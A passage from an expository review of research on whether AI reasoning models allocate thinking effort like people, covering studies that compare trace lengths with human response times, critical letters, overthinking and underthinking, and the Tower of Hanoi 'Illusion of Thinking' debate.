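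Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. The table supports this, since the most accurate model has the highest score and the one that is always wrong has the lowest. RobertM also argues that the results for model size point against the paper's conclusion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

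*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of shorter and longer attempts. A long chain of reasoning can justify more answers to a question than a short one, which may justify only one or two. Long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered. This explanation fits the results, but an experiment that assigned lengths at random would be a better test. The study came closest to such an experiment when the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets. Error-incoherence then fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't always produce more inconsistency.

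More computing can also reduce inconsistency directly. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at each question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the third model in the table, averaging eight attempts would cut variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and total error from 0.60 to 0.18. But this takes eight times as much computing, so a resource-rational system would often leave some of the variance in place. The agent that samples until one option leads by two uses its samples well, yet it is wrong 15.5% of the time, and its errors differ from one attempt to the next.

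The study is therefore weak evidence against the third view. A system approaches optimal choice when its total error falls, whatever mix of bias and variance remains. Total error fell as the Qwen3 models grew, and it fell fastest on the hardest questions. But the results count against a stronger version of the view, in which growing larger is enough to make a system a reliable optimiser.

### What each view predicts

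The three views overlap, because a system could follow the resource-rational rule, use resources quite unlike a person's, and still choose almost optimally when thinking takes little of them. Their predictions differ most on problems where people make characteristic mistakes. On these problems, an improving system must become less like people unless it shares the limits that cause the mistakes. The table gives the plain form of each view and its prediction for framing effects, which are changes in a choice caused by the wording or arrangement of the options.

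| | Models ration as people do | Models ration in their own way | Models approach optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on hard problems | Most on problems that take people longest, little on hopeless ones | Most on problems that are unfamiliar or awkward for the model, even if people find them easy | Enough to find the best answer, with less needed as skill improves |
| Stopping | When more thought seems unlikely to repay the effort, sometimes too early or too late, as with people | When the machine's own costs make it worthwhile, with restarts and parallel attempts | When more thought would almost never change the choice |
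| Response to price and stakes | Less thinking when tokens are expensive, more when mistakes matter | Depends on which costs training or the operator has passed on to the model | The amount of thinking may change, but the choice rarely does |
| Framing effects | Similar to people's, and larger when effort is low | Present, but often in different places | Shrink towards zero |
| Change with capability | The likeness lasts as long as computing is scarce | The differences persist, and change as the machine's limits change | Choices improve, and the likeness fades where people make mistakes |

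## Do models think longer about the problems people find hard?

The best-known test of whether models write the most on the problems that take people the longest comes from Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Within about six months, the journal published three critical letters and a reply to each.

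### Seven tasks and two correlations

De Varda and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek R1 the same problems from seven tasks. They timed people's responses to the millisecond, but for the model they counted the tokens in its traces, because, as MIT News explains, its speed depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. In the ARC challenge, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The table describes the other six tasks and gives Hu and Wang's numbers for the versions they later used.

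| Task | What the solver does | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | Adds or subtracts small numbers | 84 | 60 for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Does the same with the numbers spelled out | 84 | 60 for both formats |
| Syllogisms | Solves short problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Combines comparisons, such as A above B and B above C | 84 | 310 |
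| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

Within a task, the correlation between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning traces averaged 0.57, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. Squaring the correlation shows that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation differs considerably between tasks, from 0.34 to 0.89 (Davidson, 2026, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*), or from about 12% of the variation to 79%.

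Across tasks, de Varda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between people's average response time and the model's average trace length. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and the ARC challenge took the most. This correlation was likely to be higher than those within tasks, because averaging removes most of the noise in individual problems and the tasks differ far more from each other than two sums do. It also rests on only seven points, so the 95% confidence interval, by the usual formula, runs from about 0.80 to 0.996.

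A model's effort can also correlate highly with people's across tasks without depending on the difficulty of individual problems. Suppose a model wrote 200 tokens for every sum and 2,000 for every logic puzzle. If people took much longer over logic puzzles, the model would match them well across tasks, but it would write no more for a hard sum than for an easy one. The within-task correlation of 0.57 is therefore better, though less striking, evidence of how a model distributes its effort.

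De Varda and colleagues found the same result in five reasoning models besides R1, all with published weights, according to Arthur (2026) in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*.

### Allowing for the length of the question

Question length could explain part of the likeness, since people need more time to read a longer question and a model may write more just because it has more text to restate. Arthur allowed for this in a study of abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of 120 people worked through 40 of 160 problems. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the story ends with people having to make something "seem like part of the act". The right explanation is that Alec's phone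 started ringing during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

Arthur chose this task because its problems have no outward sign of difficulty. Some forms of syllogism are much harder than others, so a model could learn to write more whenever a hard form appears, without searching more thoroughly for the answer. The Alec problem has the same form as every other problem in the set.

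Problem length correlated with people's response times (0.669), even though the two explanations never differed by more than one word. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of people's times and the models' token counts that problem length predicts, and then correlate what is left.

| Model | Partial correlation with people's times | Share of the remaining variation |
|---|---|---|
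| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3, not a reasoning model | 0.20 | 4% |

All eight correlations were larger than chance would be likely to produce, so question length doesn't explain all of the similarity between models and people. But most of the differences between problems remain unexplained. Some of that is noise in the human times, which no model could predict. Arthur estimated the size of this noise and found that gpt-oss-120b accounted for about 35% of the variation that a perfect predictor could have captured.

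DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so comparing them is the closest the study comes to comparing one model before and after training for reasoning. R1's traces matched people's times better than V3's step-by-step answers did, but with 160 problems a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Arthur suggests that V3 can manage these everyday stories with general knowledge, and that harder mysteries would reveal a difference between the two models. Until somebody tests that, the study gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning produced the likeness to people.

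The table comes from a single run of each model, in which the software always picked the most probable next token. When Arthur sampled tokens from gpt-oss-20b with some randomness and averaged 25 runs, its correlation rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. Correlations from single runs tend to understate the similarity between models and people, because one trace is a noisy measure of how much a model typically writes on a problem.

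### Choices with no right answer

Davidson's study shows more precisely how much depends on averaging. It also covers a kind of problem that developers rarely use to train reasoning, because nobody can check the answer. Davidson asked 1,854 adults in the United States which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Each person judged 15 pairs. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, then judged the same pairs.

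Davidson set the difficulty of the problems in advance, while the other studies measured it by watching people solve them. Judging between two posts is easy if one contains a racist slur and the other contains no offensive word. It is harder if both contain the same slur, because the judge has to look at other features, such as the topic, the author, the replies and the number of likes. The posts have the same format and nearly the same length, and Davidson adjusted for the small differences in length that remained for some models.

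People took 31% longer when the two posts used the same language, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. A person's time also includes reading and clicking, so the larger increases don't necessarily mean that the models overreacted. Suppose someone needs 6 seconds to read a pair and click, plus 2 seconds to think about an easy choice or 4.5 seconds to think about a hard one. The total rises by 31%, from 8 seconds to 10.5, while the thinking time more than doubles.

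The correlation between how long people took and trace length was very low for single decisions, but it rose steeply when Davidson averaged over pairs that had features in common.

| What Davidson compared | Number of points | Correlation, lowest to highest model | Highest correlation possible given noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | About 27,000 | 0.15 to 0.19 | Not estimated this way |
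| Pairs with the same slurs, topics and author identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Pairs with the same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pairs with the same slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

For single decisions, Davidson estimated that even a predictor capturing the separate effect of every feature in the experiment would reach a correlation of only about 0.26. The rest of the variation comes from combinations of features and from other sources, such as distraction. Averaging alone doesn't produce the high correlations, because when Davidson put the pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. They rose only when the pairs in a group were difficult for the same reason.

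These results help to explain why de Varda and colleagues found 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. The kinds of problem that take people more thought are largely the ones that take models more thought, but the match is much weaker for individual problems. An operator could use trace length to pick out types of post for human moderators to check, as Davidson suggests, but it would poorly predict how long a particular person will need for a particular post.

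### What a bird and a car have in common

The letters in the journal mostly accepted that the correlation exists but disputed what it means. In one letter, Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. According to Hu and Wang's summary, the letter compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both would take longer to make a longer journey, but studying the car's engine would not explain how the bird's wings work.

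Vankov and colleagues give an example of the danger. Researchers presented the language model Centaur in *Nature* as able to predict human behaviour and guide theories of the mind. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could repeat 256 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. Its agreement with people in other experiments had not revealed this difference.

De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was at the rational level, not the algorithmic level. An algorithmic claim is about the steps a system takes, while a rational one is about the problem it has to solve and what a good solution would look like. Someone who adds on their fingers and someone who uses an abacus follow different steps, but both need longer when there are more numbers to add. De Varda and colleagues also called the likeness an empirical fact that needs an explanation, whatever the mechanism.

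The reply is fair, and resource rationality is a theory at this level. But accepting the reply means dropping any claim that the correlation shows how models think. The correlation also does not establish that people and models are alike at the rational level, because good use of thinking depends on what each system gains by thinking longer and what it gives up. Harder problems could take both of them longer even if neither had any reason to limit its thinking.

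### When extra tokens change nothing

Vankov and colleagues tested whether reasoning tokens improve a model's accuracy. They argued that if the model were thinking as people do, it should do better with a longer reasoning trace and worse with a shorter one. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort, and also with the trace removed. In five of the six, these changes had minimal effect on accuracy.

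They also compared 12 sums with single-digit and double-digit numbers. People took longer over the double-digit sums, but the model wrote roughly the same amount for both. Other traces were long for no obvious reason, such as the critics' example, cited by Hu and Wang, of a lengthy trace for 2 + 2. Based on these results, Hu and Wang suggest that models copy trace lengths from training examples.

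De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and follow the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. They attributed the long trace for 2 + 2 to a minimum trace length, which stands out on a trivial sum. Above that minimum, they said, traces grow with complexity.

Average accuracy can also hide an effect on the hardest problems. Arthur compared low and high effort in gpt-oss-20b, and overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. High effort gained eight correct answers on those 52 problems and lost two on the other 108. More reasoning helped this model only where people struggled, which is roughly what a theory of rational thinking would predict. But the result comes from one small model and a difference of eight answers.

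The finding by Vankov and colleagues does more damage to the claim that models ration their thinking than to the correlation between their token counts and people's response times. If a model can answer nearly as well without a trace, most of its tokens are wasted, even if their number still rises and falls with those response times. An agent that weighed the benefit of each token against any penalty for producing it would have left most of them out. People waste effort this way too, as the learners who studied far too long showed, but it would be odd to cite such waste as evidence that the model economises.

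### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether effort changes the correlation with people, after Vankov and colleagues had examined whether it changes accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels on six of the original tasks, leaving out the ARC challenge because it depends heavily on vision.

The correlations hardly changed with the effort setting. Across tasks, they were 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the task and the model, but varied little between effort levels. Hu and Wang concluded that models learn during training how to distribute effort among problems, and that the setting only limits how much they can write.

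The test was too weak to establish this. With two models and six tasks, Hu and Wang had only 12 pairs of correlations for each comparison between effort levels. Their three Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if effort matters by their probability if it doesn't, were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. Someone who began with even odds would still see about a 30% chance that effort matters. The convention Hu and Wang follow requires a factor below one third for even moderate evidence against an effect.

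The effort setting also barely changed the length of the traces. In arithmetic, the ratio of tokens at high effort to tokens at low effort was about 1.0, and the changes in the other tasks were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang say in their method that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to alter trace length, yet they treat this failure as a finding about how the setting works. They may be right, but the test can't show whether the correlation would stay the same if trace length did change.

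Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways:

- addition with subtraction
- sums without carrying and sums with carrying
- two numbers with three
- one digit with two

The 48 comparisons covered numerals and words, in both models and at all three effort levels. In 47 of them, the model wrote more for the kind of sum that takes people longer. In the other, which came from the smaller model, the difference was practically zero.

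The figure of 47 out of 48 overstates the evidence. The traces for arithmetic were almost the same length at every effort level, so the experiment effectively contains about 16 comparisons, each repeated three times. Sixteen results in the expected direction would still be very unlikely by chance, but any system that writes down its steps would produce several of them, because a sum with three numbers takes more steps and is longer to copy out than a sum with two.

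Carrying is a better test because it makes a sum harder without making it longer to read. People took reliably longer on sums with carrying when the sums were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. The larger model also wrote reliably more for carrying in numerals, at every effort level, while the smaller one did not. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that models match people better as they get larger. The evidence is suggestive, but a clear effect in one format and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the formats differ.

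It also reduces the conflict with Vankov and colleagues over digits. Hu and Wang had 168 arithmetic problems, compared with Vankov and colleagues' 12, so they could detect small differences in trace length. Traces probably do get longer as sums get harder, but much less than people's solving times do.

Some evidence also counts against the critics' suggestion that models copy lengths from worked examples. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's traces, so it should preserve the likeness if copying were the whole explanation, but Hu and Wang report that distillation markedly reduces it. Davidson adds that the content-moderation posts are unlike the problems developers use to reward reasoning, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the right length for them. Davidson accepts that it might still have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

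### Whether the trace is the thinking

Yueqing Hu, one of the two researchers behind the effort study, had earlier raised a different objection in his own letter to the journal. He suggested that the text in a trace may be "performative scaffolding", which helps the model produce the text that follows but doesn't describe the computation that leads to the answer. If so, counting the trace's tokens might not measure how much thinking the model did.

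Hu's doubt has good support. De Varda himself told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. Arthur describes research in which meaningless filler tokens successfully replaced a written chain of reasoning on some tasks, and other research in which models reasoned without writing any words.

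De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can predict how long people take even if the trace is not faithful. People's spoken accounts of their thinking are often unreliable too, yet psychologists still learn something from their response times.

The reply holds for the amount of computation, because every token takes another run of the network, whether it is a step in a proof or a row of dots. But length may not reflect how much computation the answer required. A model could reach its answer after 200 tokens and write another 1,800, or do more within each run of the network and write very little. Hu and Wang mention a finer measure, based on how deep into the network's layers the work on each token goes, which might help distinguish these cases.

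There is also some evidence that the content of traces, and not just their length, reflects a problem's difficulty. Three raters read 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about the social media posts. When the two posts used different slurs, the summaries always mentioned the language and usually gave a brief explanation. When the language was the same, 95% of summaries mentioned the topic, compared with 78% when it differed, and they also mentioned replies and likes more often. The model seems to have turned to the features that could still distinguish the posts, much as a person would. But these were summaries, not the traces themselves, and Davidson can't rule out that they justify a choice the model had already made.

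Whether a trace faithfully shows how a model reached its answer matters little for comparing difficulty, but it matters a great deal for the claim that models ration their thinking. Tokens that play no part in reaching the answer cannot be a sensible use of effort.

### Difficulty without a price

The correlations don't necessarily show that models trade accuracy for less thinking, because they come largely from models that may have had no incentive to think less. The reward that DeepSeek published for R1-Zero, for example, does not penalize the use of more tokens. V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote somewhat more on the stories that took people longer. As in the maze experiment, models and people could both spend longer on the same problems because those problems require more work, even if they don't share a need to ration their thinking.

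Whether models register difficulty still matters to the first view, because an agent cannot ration its thinking sensibly unless its effort varies with the problem. The models in these studies meet this condition, since the amount they write varies between questions, even on posts with no right answer. Their short traces for posts with very different language also look like satisficing, because the models seem to stop searching once they find one clear difference. But an agent whose thinking used no time or other resources would also lose nothing by stopping there, if the remaining features could not change its choice.

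The evidence is quite compatible with the second view. Even gpt-oss-120b, which matched people best on the abductive problems, left nearly two thirds of the predictable variation in people's times unexplained. Some of that variation presumably comes from problems that are hard for a model and easy for a person, or the reverse. Nobody has yet shown how much comes from models and people having different limits and how much from habits the models learned in training.

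Average trace length also can't show whether a model gives up on hopeless problems, because it mixes successful and failed attempts. Wang, who compared the two kinds of attempt at the same problems, writes that trace length "captures the signal and misses the control".

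## Do models stop when more thinking no longer helps?

Wang compared successful attempts with failed ones to see what people and models do once a problem proves hard. The study reuses the data that de Varda and colleagues released, along with detailed human records for visual puzzles (the ARC challenge), intuitive reasoning and relational reasoning. It covers six open-weight reasoning models from four organisations.

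### Successes and failures on the same problem

Researchers have to compare the times of successes and failures on the same problem, because hard problems take longer and also produce more failures. Suppose people solve an easy puzzle 90% of the time, taking 60 seconds when they succeed and 50 when they fail. They solve a hard puzzle 30% of the time, taking 200 seconds when they succeed and 160 when they fail. Successes take longer on both puzzles. But if equal numbers of people try each puzzle and a researcher pools all the attempts, successes average 95 seconds and failures 146, because most of the failures come from the hard puzzle.

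The real data on visual puzzles show the same reversal. People spent less time on the puzzles they solved more often, but on a given puzzle, successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones. Wang therefore gave each problem its own baseline and measured whether successes were longer or shorter than failures relative to it. The analysis uses the logarithm of duration, so it measures proportional differences. The table converts these to percentages, assuming natural logarithms.

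| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones | Gap between models and people in a joint analysis (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (possibly chance) | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

On visual puzzles, people who failed tended to finish sooner than those who succeeded, while models that failed wrote more than those that succeeded. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a gap of −0.66, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). The differences were in the same direction for intuitive reasoning, although the difference among people was small.

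The results for relational reasoning are harder to interpret. When Wang analysed the models by themselves, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as people's were. The joint analysis implies instead that the models' failures were about 64% longer. The two results differ because the joint analysis assumes that a problem lengthens human and model attempts in the same proportion. It includes about 13,500 human attempts and only 348 model attempts, so its estimate of how long each problem should take is based mostly on human times. If the models failed mainly on problems that take them unusually long compared with people, the joint analysis would attribute the extra length to failure. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to show which result is right.

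The visual puzzles give firmer evidence because the separate analyses already give results in opposite directions. But the data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the model result comes mostly from comparing different models, and a weak model that always writes at length could produce it. Wang checked this by accounting for each system's typical length, and the gap grew to −0.94. However, the four models with enough usable answers solved only about 5% to 20% of the puzzles, so the comparison rests on rather few successes.

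The human records don't identify participants, so many of the short failures could come from people who rush through every puzzle and never judge a particular one hopeless. Wang's title, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, may therefore partly describe a difference between careful and careless people. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same person across many puzzles.

### What happens during the longer attempts

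People solve the visual puzzles by colouring in a grid on a screen, and the records include the number of actions they took. Longer attempts included more actions, so people were generally still working and hadn't just left the puzzle open. Some of the extra time may have been spent filling in the answer, since a correct grid has to be complete and an abandoned one doesn't. That can't explain the extra time on the relational problems, where people only choose between two answers and successes still took 52% longer.

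Wang compared the wording of the models' failed and successful traces of similar length. On visual puzzles, failed traces contained about 0.4 more expressions of doubt per 1,000 characters. On relational problems, they repeated more five-word sequences. Neither difference appeared reliably on the other task, and self-corrections were about equally common in failed and successful traces on both tasks. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong, so training for reasoning can't be the only cause of the extra length.

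Hedging and repetition suggest that some of the extra text achieved little, but they don't prove it, because a person who says "wait, maybe not" may be about to find a mistake.

### Closed models and repeated attempts

Wang's data include no closed commercial models, but Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025) timed several in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, using 1,766 multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. The medians were 3.6 and 3.0 seconds for the deep-reasoning version of Microsoft Copilot, and 3.5 and 3.0 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace before answering, took 0.2 seconds for both.

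These results are compatible with Wang's but add little support. Nguyen and colleagues didn't hold the question fixed, so harder questions could have caused both the delays and the errors. They also sent questions in batches of ten and timed each batch as a whole. They didn't test people on the same questions.

Repeated attempts by one model at the same problem give a cleaner comparison. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment with 128 attempts per problem, in which longer attempts at the same problem tended to be less accurate. The researchers then cut off wrong attempts partway and had the model continue from there several times. For most wrong attempts, continuing from the first 20% of the text made success considerably less likely than starting afresh. The researchers suggest that a bad start makes the model both write more and fail.

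### Why a long failure can be reasonable

An agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows the result. Suppose a model has written 10,000 tokens without finding an answer, and another 10,000 would give it a 20% chance. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.00001, continuing adds 0.2 to the expected reward and 0.1 to the penalty. The model should continue, even though four times out of five it will fail after 20,000 tokens. At a 5% chance it should stop. A model rewarded only for correct answers should continue even at a 1% chance, and GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers could make its failures even longer.

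Failures can take longer than successes even if the agent uses the same stopping rule every time. For the sampling agent that stops when one option leads by two, right and wrong answers take equally long on average if every sample has the same chance of being right. But suppose half its attempts start from a good approach, where each sample is right 90% of the time, and half from a poor one, where each is right 55% of the time, and the agent can't distinguish the two. It averages 2.4 samples with the good approach and 4.0 with the poor one. Most successes come from the good approach and nearly all failures from the poor one, so successes average 3.0 samples and failures 3.9.

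The failures are about 30% longer, close to the difference Wang found on visual puzzles. But this agent never gives up. A person who sees that an approach isn't working and abandons the puzzle will produce short failures. Quitting is sensible if the person has judged the chances of success correctly, but premature if a little more work would have solved the puzzle. Wang adds that people and models might expect the same improvement from another step but value it differently, because people have other things to do.

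So we can't tell from the length of failed attempts whether people or models stop at a better time, because that depends on how much the chance of success would have risen with more thinking.

### Assigning budgets at random

Wang proposes measuring this by giving the same model the same problem many times, with a token budget chosen at random for each run. When the model finishes or runs out of tokens, the researchers obtain its final answer by the same procedure every time. They estimate

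p(correct | do(B = b), model, item),

which is the probability of a correct answer when the researchers set the budget *B* to *b* tokens. The word "do" distinguishes a length that somebody has imposed from one that the model happened to reach.

For example, the sampling agent is right on 84% of attempts that end after two samples but only 70% of longer ones. The extra samples raised accuracy on the longer attempts, even though this comparison could suggest that longer thinking lowers it. Any attempt that continues past two samples has one vote for each option at that point, so stopping there would mean guessing, with a 50% chance of being right. Continuing raised accuracy on these attempts to 70%.

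If accuracy in Wang's experiment rises with the token budget, long traces that end in wrong answers could be part of a sensible policy. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens are wasted. Researchers could also check whether hedging and repetition increase after accuracy stops improving.

Much of the existing evidence compares reasoning traces whose length was determined by the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek R1 for each of 30 difficult competition problems. On many problems, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. Regardless of trace length, R1 was always right on shorter numbers and almost always wrong on numbers longer than 12 digits.

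The researchers suggest two reasons for the fall. R1 may start on a wrong path and keep trying until it stops without solving the problem, in which case the length is mostly a result of its difficulty. Or it may find the right answer and then abandon it, in which case the extra thinking causes the error. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens without harming the answer, from harmful overthinking, which turns right answers into wrong ones.

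Cutting traces short comes closer to Wang's proposal. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also describes a test on grade-school mathematics that capped R1's thinking at limits ranging from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Without a cap, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and the researchers could remove nearly half of its output without substantially reducing accuracy. R1 clearly thought for too long on these problems by any standard that counts token use as a drawback.

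*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a larger study, found a similar surplus on four groups of benchmarks. On average, six open models wrote 64.3% of their thinking tokens after measured accuracy peaked. Accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the waste, because the researchers located each peak after seeing the whole trace. If accuracy had varied at random, it would still have peaked somewhere before the end. The study also found that most later steps didn't change accuracy, which is better evidence that the extra thinking achieved little.

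Researchers usually force a model to stop thinking by inserting the marker that closes its reasoning trace, but *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer and then produce the marker again themselves. They did this more often when the reasoning so far would have led to a wrong answer. Experiments that limit thinking therefore have to count the tokens written after the cut-off, or they will credit a short budget with the results of thinking done after it ran out.

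### Asking models to think longer

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used token budgets or effort levels to make models think more or less. They also had models answer each question five times, choosing for themselves how long to think, then ranked those attempts from shortest to longest and compared the two sets of results. In one task, the model is given two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are. Another is a logic puzzle in which the model uses clues to work out who has which job, house or other attribute.

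| Model and task | Accuracy as requested length rises | Accuracy as self-chosen length rises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, counting | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1, counting with five distractions | No comparable fall | Falls from 70% to 30% |
| OpenAI o3, counting | Stable | Slight fall |
| Claude Opus 4, logic puzzles | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |
| OpenAI o3, logic puzzles | Mostly no clear change | Falls |
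| DeepSeek R1, logic puzzles | Falls | Falls more steeply |

Claude Opus 4 did worse on the counting questions as its reasoning got longer, both when it was asked to reason more and when it chose its own length, so the longer reasoning probably caused some of the errors. It would reach the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers. R1's accuracy on the same questions collapsed only when it chose its own length, which suggests that its long traces were mainly a sign of confusion. Gema and colleagues instead conclude from the logic puzzles that models overthink more when they choose their own length. Their test can't fully separate these explanations, because asking for more reasoning lengthened the traces only modestly.

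Longer reasoning also changed what models relied on. When predicting students' grades, Claude Opus 4 gradually gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of real students and their grades largely prevented this. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that more thinking can hurt, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

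Thinking helps little on some problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that the gains from more reasoning level off on questions that depend on knowing facts. A person who has never learned a date usually can't work it out either, and an efficient agent would recognise this and stop.

### Giving up too early

A model can keep working on a problem but give up too soon on each approach. *The Deterministic Horizon* summarises research on this "underthinking", which found that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Such a model needs to follow one approach for longer, even if it should use fewer tokens overall.

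Reasoning models have also written less as problems became harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle, making each one harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 for *n* disks.

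As the puzzles got harder, the models used more thinking tokens until their accuracy approached zero. They then used fewer, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the models often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

Under the value-of-computation rule, a model should think less about a nearly hopeless problem, though Shojaee and colleagues call the fall counterintuitive and see it as a limit on the models' reasoning. The fall doesn't contradict Wang's finding that failed attempts run long, because Shojaee and colleagues compared puzzles of different difficulty, while Wang compared attempts at the same problem. But writing less would be a sensible decision only if the model could tell that more thinking wouldn't help, and it might have stopped for other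 reasons.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the models were avoiding very long answers. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Most models failed before nine disks, however, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. When asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without being able to carry out the moves.

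Lawsen's other objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is more damaging. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. A model that recognises a puzzle is impossible is right to stop early, but Lawsen does not report how often the models recognised this.

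Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks, and it still used fewer tokens per request beyond that point, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. On river crossings that have a solution, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions, and it used the most tokens there, roughly as an efficient agent would.

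When the researchers had two copies of the model take turns on the Tower of Hanoi, the copies did worse and no longer gave up. In most trials they made legal moves back and forth without finishing. The same model can therefore stop early or continue uselessly depending on the setup, so it is hard to conclude that it follows a single rule for when to stop. The details are uncertain because each configuration had only ten trials.

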